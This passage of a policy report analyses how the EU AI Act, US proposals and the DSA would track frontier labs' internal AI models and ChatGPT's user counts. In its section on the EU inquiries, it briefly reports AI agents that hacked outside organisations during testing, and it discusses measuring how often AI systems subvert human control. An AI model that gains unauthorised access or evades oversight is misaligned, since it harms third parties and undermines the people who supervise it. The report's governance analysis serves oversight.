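Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Signatories to the code's safety chapter prepare a Model Report for the AI Office when they place such a model on the market.

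Of the documents these laws require, Model Reports contain some of the best information on internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the relevant parts of the code. A report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must cover the versions the developer uses as well as those it sells, which could reveal a version with weaker safeguards that only employees can use. The developer must also outline how it intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

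A separate model that the company never sells would not get its own report. Kwon and Casper find that the AI Office would mainly have the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures, for such a model. After a model's release, the developer must update its report when the model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides which changes are material. A series of small improvements could add up to a large one without an update.

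Incident reports have a wider scope, because the code requires them throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases it. Kwon and Casper list serious cybersecurity breaches among the reportable events. The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold but seems to fit this description much better. Like California's reports, though, these would show the AI Office only what went wrong, not how the developer normally uses its models.

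### Whether the Act covers models used only internally

Developers may use a model for months before placing it on the market. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before release, and cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The Act does not expressly state whether its duties apply before release, or to models that are never released.

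The argument that the Act covers internal use begins with its distinction between models and systems. A system combines a model with the software, tools and permissions that people need to use it. The Act applies to companies that put a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the equivalent provision mentions only placing them on the market. But Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most serious internal uses require a system, because a model can't edit code or run experiments without access to tools.

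Recital 97 has an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits that exception to models without systemic risk, so a developer couldn't use it for a frontier model.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* takes the narrower view that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. This is closer to the ordinary meaning, since few people would say a company had put a model on the market by letting its own engineers use it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital can help a court interpret an unclear article but cannot override a clear one, so the case that the Act covers models used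 only internally depends heavily on whether judges find the articles unclear.

Pistillo points out an odd consequence of the narrow view. If the Act covers internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it could apply to an in-house tool built on a weak, specialised model but not to one built on the company's most capable model.

Two research exemptions make it less clear what developers must document. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that someone builds specifically for scientific research and development and uses for nothing else. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

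The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. On this basis, a model trained only to study how deception arises would be exempt, but one that helps build the company's next product would not. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because particle physics is plainly scientific despite its enormous scale, and a scientific discovery about AI can end up in a product a few months later.

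Whether the Act applies also depends on location. A developer could let only its American staff use a model, but the Act can still apply to a foreign system if people use its output in the EU. The invented cases below show how these rules might work together.

| Case | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Engineers in Paris use an unreleased frontier model every day to write product code | Covered, if courts follow Recital 97 |
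| Researchers train a small model only to study deception, in a sealed environment | Exempt as scientific research |
| A developer tests a new model before anyone uses it for ordinary work | Probably exempt as testing before release |
| Staff in California use a model, and neither it nor its output reaches the EU | Probably not covered |

The argument for covering the Paris engineers is stronger than the argument against, because the Commission has already rejected the most obvious exception for frontier models. But Kwon and Casper are right that key boundaries remain untested. A developer that preferred the narrow view could decide that it had nothing to notify. The AI Office has the power to request documents, but it might never learn that the model existed, and so wouldn't know what to request.

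### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require a developer to correct problems or reduce risks. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. A request for information can go beyond the documentation form, so the AI Office could ask how many internal models a company has if it needed the answer to check compliance.

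Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could be fined at most €15 million, which might not deter it.

The European Commission says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and intends to use its formal powers when those are not enough. Dialogues could get answers faster than a legal dispute would. Much of the information could also come from informal exchanges, with different questions for each company.

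Staffing may limit how much the AI Office can check. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 employees in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. The office has also opened a confidential channel where people who work with developers can report violations (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). An employee could use it to reveal an internal model that the company had not told the office about.

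The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It left the text of Articles 52 and 53 unchanged and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the package also made the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. One office can now examine both a chatbot and the model behind it, which should make it easier to connect information about the two.

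### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case involved an attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's involved a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing.

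The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that their voluntary disclosures were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The answers on monitoring could include information about internal deployment.

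*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Officially, it has only requested information and is still assessing the replies.

Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers question whether the Act applies. The companies' best argument is probably Article 2(8), which excludes testing before release. Article 2(6), which exempts models developed solely for scientific research, is a poor fit for a general-purpose model that a company intends to sell.

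The Commission could point out that Article 2(8) covers only testing done before a model goes on the market or into service, so it gives little protection to a model that customers in the EU can already use. OpenAI's attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so the exemption might apply to the unreleased model but not to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other answer relies on Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The code applies this duty to a model's whole life, including before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, the exemption lets a company conduct tests without following every rule in the Act, but the company must still consider how those tests might affect others.

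This seems a reasonable way to reconcile the two articles, though it is weaker for a model the company never intends to release. If Article 55 doesn't yet apply to such a model, the company has no duty under that article to assess the model's risks. A ruling for the Commission would help it demand records about unreleased models, but if the companies won, it might have to wait until each model reached the market.

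### What the files leave out

None of these duties requires a developer to say who owns it, who appoints its directors or how many chips it controls. The training-time entry can show how many chips a developer used for one model, but not whether it owned or rented them. As under the state laws, a company doesn't have to document anything just because it owns chips.

The required documentation also includes no inventory of where a model is in use. The list of release channels could show that a company sells a model through an app and a cloud service, but not how many people use it or which governments have bought it. A separate EU database covers some high-risk systems, and the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

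Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories, while Meta has not signed and X has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and X still have to comply with the Act, but they can propose another way of showing that they do. They don't have to use the standard form, so they could record training compute less precisely or leave out chip-days, which Annex XI doesn't specifically mention. Meta, one of the largest owners of AI compute, also hasn't committed to producing Model Reports.

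## What a report on internal deployment should contain

Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found gaps in how all four treat models that companies use in-house. It is often unclear whether the rules cover a particular internal use. Companies assess a model at set points, but their engineers keep changing it. The EU's AI Office cannot request documents about a model it doesn't know exists, and American regulators usually face the same problem.

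Constant change is a bigger problem for internal models than for released ones. Customers build products on the models they buy, so a developer has a reason to keep those models stable. Its own engineers can retrain an internal model on company code every day, connect it to new tools, or copy it into several versions that develop separately. Kwon and Casper find a weakness in both the state laws and the EU's code of practice, which let the company decide what changes are large enough to report.

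Companies also use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, designed to comply with any request. A report on the released version could therefore describe a more restricted system than the one employees use. A useful report would describe the versions staff were using on a fixed date, and a large change between reporting dates would require an extra report.

### Why regulators can't ask about models they don't know exist

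Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system. But the bill defines deployment as releasing a system, or giving access to it, outside the developer's custody, so this ban would not apply to a model that stays in-house.

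Before the department can request an internal model's weights, it has to know that the company has a model the bill covers. To know that, it needs facts such as how much compute the company used to train the model and what the model can do, but those facts are in files the department can get only by requesting them. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful system for years in breach of the bill, and officials would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the system.

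The problem is less severe for famous companies. Officials already know that OpenAI and Google build frontier models, and they could ask both for a list of every model in use, if courts read the power the bill gives them that broadly. A well-funded laboratory that had never released anything might escape notice. New York's registration rule will help identify developers, but not their internal models.

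A duty to file without being asked would solve this problem, provided the law says clearly when the duty begins. Kwon and Casper describe two approaches. The duty could depend on how a model is used, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This trigger fits the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company's own description. The duty could instead begin once the company has used a certain amount of compute to run the model. That is easier to verify but might cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The compute trigger seems the better starting point for tracking because companies would have less room to dispute it.

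They also suggest penalties, including a ban on releasing models until a company shows that it follows the rules internally. The ban would seriously threaten a company with customers but would do little to one that planned to keep its best model for itself. They also suggest personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal systems, which would apply to both kinds of company.

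### Fifteen questions for developers

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions about internal models' capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. Several ask in general terms what safeguards a company has, how it tests them and what it does when a model behaves worryingly. These are the questions most useful for tracking:

| Question | What the answer would contain |
|---|---|
| How do internal models relate to public ones? | Whether they belong to the same family, or are fine-tuned or distilled (trained on another model's outputs) |
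| How do their capabilities differ from public models'? | Any large jump in an important field, such as cyberattacks |
| What share of internal inference do they account for? | A monthly average, measured in FLOP, chip-hours or units of text |
| What tasks do they perform? | Coding, AI research, evaluations, producing training data |
| How long do they run without human steering? | Seconds, minutes, hours or days |
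| How many changes to the training pipeline do human experts review? | A percentage and the method of review |
| Which uses does the company prohibit? | For example, letting a model change its own weights |
| Who has access? | The approximate number of employees, their seniority and any tiers of access |

Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report over a section in a system card, because a system card appears only when a company releases a model and could leave out work that didn't contribute to that release.

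The inference question is less useful for tracking because it covers only shares of *internal* inference, which excludes the compute a company uses to serve customers. A company could move half its machines from customers to its own researchers and still report the same share. Reporting internal use as a share of all the company's compute would reveal the move.

### Which answers reveal power inside a company

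Charnock and colleagues say that knowing who has access to powerful internal systems can help outsiders assess how concentrated control over them is. This information means little without information about capabilities, since a few executives having sole use of a mediocre model is no cause for concern. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warns that automating research inside a leading company could widen the gap between its internal models and the ones the public can use. The company could then gain great economic power, or an advantage in a field such as cyber operations or persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative but plausible.

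Human review affects how much power a company's leaders have, as well as safety. A large research staff limits what leaders can do, because employees who object to an instruction can refuse, complain or tell a journalist. If models write most changes to the training pipeline and nobody reads them, leaders need fewer people to cooperate. The length of unsupervised runs also helps show how much leaders depend on staff. The list of prohibited uses is less informative, because none of the 15 questions covers who can waive a prohibition.

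Charnock and colleagues recommend four priorities for companies that can't answer everything: which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how their internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards they have, and how many changes to the training pipeline get human review. These priorities are sensible for preventing accidents, but they leave out access and compute.

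Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has and how long each has been running, but gave these questions lower priority. For tracking, the number of internal models should rank much higher. It is easy to compare from quarter to quarter and would take little work to report, since they expect companies to compile an inventory of their internal models anyway.

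### What disclosure could cost developers

Charnock and colleagues concede that these reports could harm the companies that file them. Information about compute or model families might alert competitors to a new training run long before the model is released. If one company moved a lot of compute into internal research, its competitors might speed up their own research. Descriptions of how staff use models could reveal valuable methods, and details of safeguards could help attackers. Companies might also avoid examining their own practices too closely if they had to publish what they found.

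Their main remedy is to publish a general summary and give the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators, under confidentiality agreements where necessary. A company could also delay publishing some facts, such as which family a new model belongs to. To limit the burden of testing, it could report benchmark scores (results on standard tests) only after a major update or every 90 days. They do not estimate how much staff time the reports would take, though they expect most of the work to come at the start.

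These remedies protect trade secrets and security well, but they would keep much of the information about power from the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could summarise or privately share certain items, which include compute allocation and details of who has access. A summary could still be useful if it had to include numbers. Publishing that "fewer than 50" employees can use the strongest model would reveal almost nothing about how the model works.

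### Measuring how much AI research is automated

Several of the 15 questions concern the use of AI to build better AI, which could be the main way a lead inside one company grows. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far this automation could go, and identifies evidence that could help resolve the disagreement.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that include how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert human control, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. A laboratory that spends $600 million on researchers and $1.4 billion on compute has a capital share of 70%. If it keeps the same payroll and raises its compute spending to $5.4 billion, the share rises to 90%. The increase could reflect AI systems taking over research, but the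 laboratory might just have paid more for chips or trained a larger model, so a report needs to give other measures alongside the capital share.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already reported some of this information voluntarily, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Both have published figures on staff productivity. Anthropic has also reported on its ability to oversee AI agents and intervene in their work, and OpenAI has reported on how quickly it runs experiments and how often agents need human help. Neither company has proposed a level at which it would limit automation. Each chooses its own measures, so it is hard to tell which company has automated more.

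METR published a more detailed assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main finding, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted some of the material. In August, IFP had noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up across the field. The two findings don't directly conflict, because they cover different periods and sets of models, but regular filings from every developer would make it easier to tell whether Anthropic was unusual.

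### A sample filing over two quarters

The invented filing below is from Alder, a developer with 6,000 employees. It uses questions from Charnock and colleagues and adds the number of unreleased models, the company's total compute and the number of pipeline changes.

| Item | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models in regular use | 2 | 3 |
| Strongest internal model | Kestrel, in use since November | Osprey, in use since 5 April |
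| Score on a fixed test of AI research | Kestrel 58, best public model 50 | Osprey 80, best public model 52 |
| Average compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Share of compute running models for Alder's own staff | 10% | 25% |
| Part of that share used by the strongest model | 40% | 60% |
| Employees who can use the strongest model | 1,000, at all levels | 40, all directors or above |
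| Typical run without human steering | 3 hours | 2 days |
| Changes to the training pipeline | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Changes reviewed by a human expert | 4,500 (90%) | 6,000 (30%) |
| Prohibited uses | Changing its own weights, unsupervised access to chip clusters | Changing its own weights |

Alder's total compute grew by only 20%, but the amount running its strongest model increased much more:

First quarter: 500,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 20,000 H100-equivalents

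Second quarter: 600,000 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 90,000 H100-equivalents

In three months, a small group of senior staff gained exclusive use of a much stronger model. Far fewer people could use it, so the compute available per person to run it rose from 20 H100-equivalents to 2,250. The lead over the best public model also grew, from eight points to 28.

Alder's experts reviewed more changes than before, but the share they reviewed fell from 90% to 30% because models were producing changes much faster. The number that nobody reviewed rose from 500 to 14,000. If the filing had given only the percentages, readers could not have seen either increase and might have thought that Alder had cut its reviewing staff.

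None of this proves that Alder's directors are doing anything wrong. Companies have good reasons to restrict a new model at first. Anthropic, for example, spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment before giving staff wide access. Osprey had been in use for almost the whole quarter, so a short test would not explain the restriction, though fear of theft might. If access was still limited to the same 40 people in the third quarter, initial testing would be an even less convincing explanation. A regulator could ask Alder why only directors have access and why it dropped the ban on unsupervised use of chip clusters.

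### Proposals to make these reports compulsory

In 2026, three organisations published plans for federal disclosure. The table compares their plans with the list from Charnock and colleagues, which companies could use voluntarily or regulators could adopt.

| Proposal | Schedule | Who gets the details | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Every 90 days or after a significant change | Regulators and trusted third parties | Which changes are significant, and what to publish |
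| ARI | Every quarter and within four business days of a material change | The federal government | Its own estimates of work done by AI, and which changes are material unless regulators define this |
| OpenAI | "Periodic" assessments, with no fixed dates for sharing measurements | CAISI, the federal AI testing centre | Which measurements are "appropriate", and what to redact from public reports |
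| IFP | None for measures of automation | Mostly the public | Whether to publish those measures at all |

The most demanding plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It adapts the quarterly reports and timely updates that listed companies file with the SEC. It would cover developers that have started or finished training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the revenue test in the state laws, these criteria would include a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

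ARI wants figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute doing autonomous research and the share of AI output that people examine. Estimates, such as how many hours of human work the AI replaced, could only supplement them. Developers would also have to show that human oversight was meaningful, which would depend partly on whether supervisors had time to assess each action properly. If five experts did all of Alder's second-quarter reviews over 60 working days, each would have checked 20 changes a day. Whether that left enough time for each change would depend on how complicated the changes were.

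Under this plan, the government could have learned about Alder's increased automation within days instead of at the end of the quarter. It might not have learned about the 40 directors, because ARI doesn't specifically ask who can use a model. The blueprint sorts disclosures into four categories but names only one, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. It requires public summaries only for that category, so outsiders might see Alder's falling review rate but not its compute figures. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

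OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts more emphasis on outside assessors. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically examine the most capable developers, with early attention to internal deployments and to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Developers would share "appropriate" measurements of recursive self-improvement with CAISI and publish reports with "appropriate redactions". OpenAI leaves CAISI to work out the measurements with developers, academics and others.

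In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. Developers would help design the methods and supply the data, so they could influence what counts as dangerous even if CAISI wrote the final standard. Khan also finds that the public reports lack a list of required fields, a schedule, a place to file them and someone to settle disputes over redactions. The annual audit that OpenAI proposes would not solve this, because it would check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its report was complete.

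Khan is right about self-improvement, but much of Alder's filing doesn't depend on measuring it. Alder can already count its internal models and the people who use them. Congress could require those figures now and add measures of self-improvement once researchers agree on them.

OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once the federal framework is in place. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the new measurements and assessors existed, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones worked. The losses could include California's confidential summaries of internal risk and perhaps New York's ownership statement, depending on how courts interpreted OpenAI's phrase. ARI would let federal compliance replace a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective, so New York could probably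 keep its ownership statement.

IFP wants more information to be public than either ARI or OpenAI does. Its list includes how companies divide their compute, how internal models compare with released ones, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI instead of people. But it opposes legally requiring companies to publish these measures, and instead asks employees and industry bodies to press companies to publish them. It does support mandatory disclosure of risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

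IFP also backs the disclosure provisions in two federal bills. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of internal risks, much like California's. The AI Incident Reporting Act would go further in one respect by requiring a report when an internal-only model showed, "when unprompted", that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Such a report could reveal that a model existed before it caused any harm. However, staff normally tell models what to work on, so a developer might argue that its model had been prompted and that it had nothing to report.

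One of IFP's criteria for good policy is to avoid creating a regulatory system that someone could misuse, which may explain why it prefers voluntary measures. But it also argues that the public interest in companies' automation outweighs commercial secrecy, which supports a legal duty to disclose at least as well as it supports voluntary disclosure. Alder might publish its rising test scores, but it would have much less reason to volunteer that only 40 directors could use the model that achieved them.

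## User counts under the EU Digital Services Act

Reports on internal deployment would show how many employees use a model. The EU already requires reports on public use. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on illegal content and other risks of online services, requires online platforms and search engines to publish how many people in the EU use each service per month. Since 17 February 2023, companies have had to update this figure at least every six months, averaged over the previous six months.

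The law calls these users "active recipients". If a service has at least 45 million of them, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission designates it as a very large online platform or search engine, which brings extra duties. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets the Commission rely on any information it has, so a company can't avoid designation by not publishing its user count. The Commission must end the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a year.

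### How companies count their users

The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains that a search engine must count people who submit a query and see the results, whether or not they are logged in. Someone who uses both a phone and a laptop should count once where possible, but the law doesn't allow companies to track people to check. Companies may leave out bots if they can identify them. This guidance is not binding. The Commission can set a binding method but had not done so when Google published its figures in February 2025, and companies were counting in different ways.

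Companies have to send their figures to the Commission only if it asks, and they can replace the old figure on their websites with the new one. This makes it harder to track a service's user count over time. OpenAI's page gives only the latest figure for ChatGPT, and a news site had to use an archived screenshot to recover the first. The Commission keeps a list of designated services, but the version of 6 November 2026 still gave ChatGPT's figure from the spring. Anyone who wants a complete series has to save each company's page twice a year.

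### Where an AI assistant fits

Under the DSA, a service counts as a search engine if people can use it to search, in principle, the whole web, whatever form the results take. ChatGPT fits that definition when it searches the web. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, point out that the preamble to the EU's AI Act describes this case, a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into one answer.

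The definition fits a chatbot that answers only from its training much less well. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that such a chatbot serves the same purpose as a search engine and retrieves knowledge from its parameters in a roughly similar way. But it doesn't search any websites, and the DSA's definition of a search engine's active recipient refers to "indexed" information, so their argument requires a very loose reading of the text. A private chat also isn't much like an online platform, which spreads its users' content to the public. Custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users can set up and share, come closer, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them.

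The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. By the same reasoning, any assistant that can search the web should have to publish a user count.

The use of assistants built into larger services is harder to measure. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source as saying that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The Commission can still act on Grok through X, which it designated in 2023, and it opened an investigation in January 2026. But X's count of 115.1 million users includes people who never use Grok.

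| Product | Likely treatment under the DSA | What the published count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no web search | Probably outside both categories | Nothing |
| ChatGPT | Search engine | People who use its search features |
| Grok inside X | Part of a designated platform | All of X's users |
| AI summaries in Google Search | Part of a designated search engine | All of Google Search's users |

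Google's list of services for the second half of 2024 had no entry for its Gemini assistant, and Microsoft's *EU Digital Services Act information* gives a figure for Bing but none for Copilot. WhatsApp's figure of 51.7 million users covers only Channels, its broadcasting feature, so it does not show how many people use the AI assistant in the same app.

### ChatGPT search from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has published five user counts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two, and *ChatGPT could face strictest set of EU rules* (Kroet, 2025) gives the third. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the fourth when OpenAI released it in April 2026, so that count presumably covers the six months to the end of March. The latest is in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act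 (DSA)*.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users in the EU | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 3.7 times |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.9 times |
| March 2026 (presumed) | 159.1 million | +32% |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | +17% |

The first figure is a poor baseline because OpenAI launched the search feature in October 2024, just as that period was ending. Growth has clearly slowed since, though the averages lag behind actual use. For example, if monthly users had risen steadily from 160 million in April 2026 to 210 million in September, the average would have been only 185 million.

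Some of the growth might come from existing ChatGPT users. ChatGPT can search the web without the user asking it to. If OpenAI made it search more often, people who had used ChatGPT for years could enter the count for the first time without changing their habits.

ChatGPT search was probably over the threshold by the middle of 2025, and OpenAI published a user count of 120.4 million that October. The Commission took another ten months to designate ChatGPT, which on 31 August 2026 became the first AI chatbot to receive this status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In early November the Commission's list still marked the text of the decision as "not yet available", so outsiders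 had only a short summary of its reasoning.

### Why the EU figures don't match the global totals

In September 2025 OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users worldwide. Its EU search figure for the period ending that month was 17% as large. In 2026 the worldwide total reached 1.2 billion active users, after growing by 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The latest EU figure is 15% as large as that total. These percentages can't show whether Europe's share of ChatGPT's users fell, because the EU and worldwide figures measure different things.

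| Service | Figure | Area | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | 185.6 million | EU | Monthly users of the search features |
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | 700 million | World | Weekly users of the whole product |
| Bing, late 2025 | 155 million | EU | Monthly users |
| Bing, spring 2026 | 1 billion | World | Monthly users, without AI agents |
| Google Search, late 2024 | 355.7 million | EU | Monthly signed-in accounts |
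| Google Search, late 2024 | 424.4 million | EU | Monthly signed-out sessions |

A service's weekly user count is smaller than its monthly count. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant over a four-week month. If 60 million use it every week and the other 40 million use it only once, spread evenly across the four weeks, the weekly count is 70 million.

Counting logged-out use makes an even bigger difference. Google's *Information about Monthly Active Recipients under the Digital Services Act (EU)* (2025) warns that the same person can appear many times in its figures. Google Search's accounts and sessions add up to 780 million, while the EU has about 449 million people. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the threshold of 45 million, and 132.5 million logged-out visits. AliExpress said in 2023 that counting only logged-in users would have put it below the threshold,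 according to a notice kept in husovec.eu's *DSA MAU Second Disclosure Aug2023* (2023).

Companies also disagree with the Commission about which part of a service to count. The online shop Zalando argued that only about 30 million people used the part of its site where other sellers offer goods. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's General Court ruled in September 2025 that the Commission could count all 83 million visitors, because Zalando couldn't tell which of them had seen those sellers' listings. OpenAI evidently can separate its search users from the rest. The ruling gives other AI companies a reason to do the same, since the Commission may otherwise count everyone who opens the app.

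If the Commission regularly published its own user estimates next to the companies' figures, outsiders would have a much better basis for comparing ChatGPT with Google. It has already used a single method to estimate user numbers for all designated services, when it set the yearly fees they paid for 2023, drawing on data from Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). Fees rise with user numbers, so companies have a reason to report low ones. The court annulled two companies' fee decisions because the Commission had adopted the method in the wrong legal form, but it upheld the Commission's right to use a common method, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

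### What designation adds

OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of ChatGPT at least once a year, including risks to elections, media pluralism, public health and minors, and take steps to reduce them. The duty also covers "related systems". In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for counting ordinary chat as one of these systems, even though the designation is based on search. If the Commission agrees, its supervision would cover most of what people do with ChatGPT.

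An independent auditor must check each designated service's compliance with the DSA every year. The audits do not cover a developer's safety framework. Companies publish the audit reports with confidential material removed, and Google (2025) also published its response to the auditors.

Designated services file transparency reports twice a year on a standard template, which makes them easier to compare than AI companies' voluntary reports. The template mostly covers content removal. For example, Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 records that Bing received 31 orders from EU governments to act against illegal content. Designated services must also break down their user counts by member state, which is more useful for tracking AI deployment. Unlike a single EU total, this breakdown would show whether ChatGPT reaches a much larger share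 of the public in some countries than in others.

Researchers gain the most, because approved ("vetted") researchers can request internal data and others can collect publicly accessible data from the service. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A similar study of ChatGPT could examine which sources it cites before an election. But requests for internal data must concern systemic risks or the company's efforts to reduce them, so a researcher probably couldn't ask how many chips OpenAI rents.

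The early record of this system is discouraging. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Requests about ChatGPT will go through Ireland's regulator, which may handle them differently. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission took two years after designating the shopping platform Temu to fine it €200 million for failing to assess its risks.

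### What a user count says about influence

A user count is good evidence of reach. Each month, 185.6 million people in the EU use ChatGPT search, so OpenAI's choices about which sources to show can affect public debate, and it's reasonable to supervise the company more closely than a start-up with a million users.

User counts can be a poor guide to how much a service is used, though. By the EU counts, ChatGPT search has about half as many users as Google Search, which has 364 million on the Commission's list. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query worldwide for every five that Google handles. It did not explain how it compared them, but if the ratio is roughly right, ChatGPT is much further behind Google in queries than in users.

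But a single answer from an assistant may have more influence than a page of links. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research finding that people who see an AI summary in Google's results are about half as likely to click through to other websites. Someone who reads only the summary depends on the company's choice of what to include, and a query count would not measure that dependence.

The threshold ignores how heavily people use a service. An assistant with 20 million users who each ask 300 questions a month would stay below it despite answering 6 billion questions, while one with 50 million users who each ask two would exceed it after answering only 100 million. Data on hours of use would help distinguish these cases, but the DSA doesn't require companies to publish it.

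Business customers are probably the largest omission. Many companies connect their own products to a developer's model through a programming interface (API). If a bank used OpenAI's API to build a customer-service assistant and 10 million Europeans used it, none of them would count as users of ChatGPT search. A developer that sold mainly to businesses could therefore influence many decisions while reporting few or no users. Anthropic, for example, relies on sales through cloud marketplaces, so user counts could miss much of its activity.

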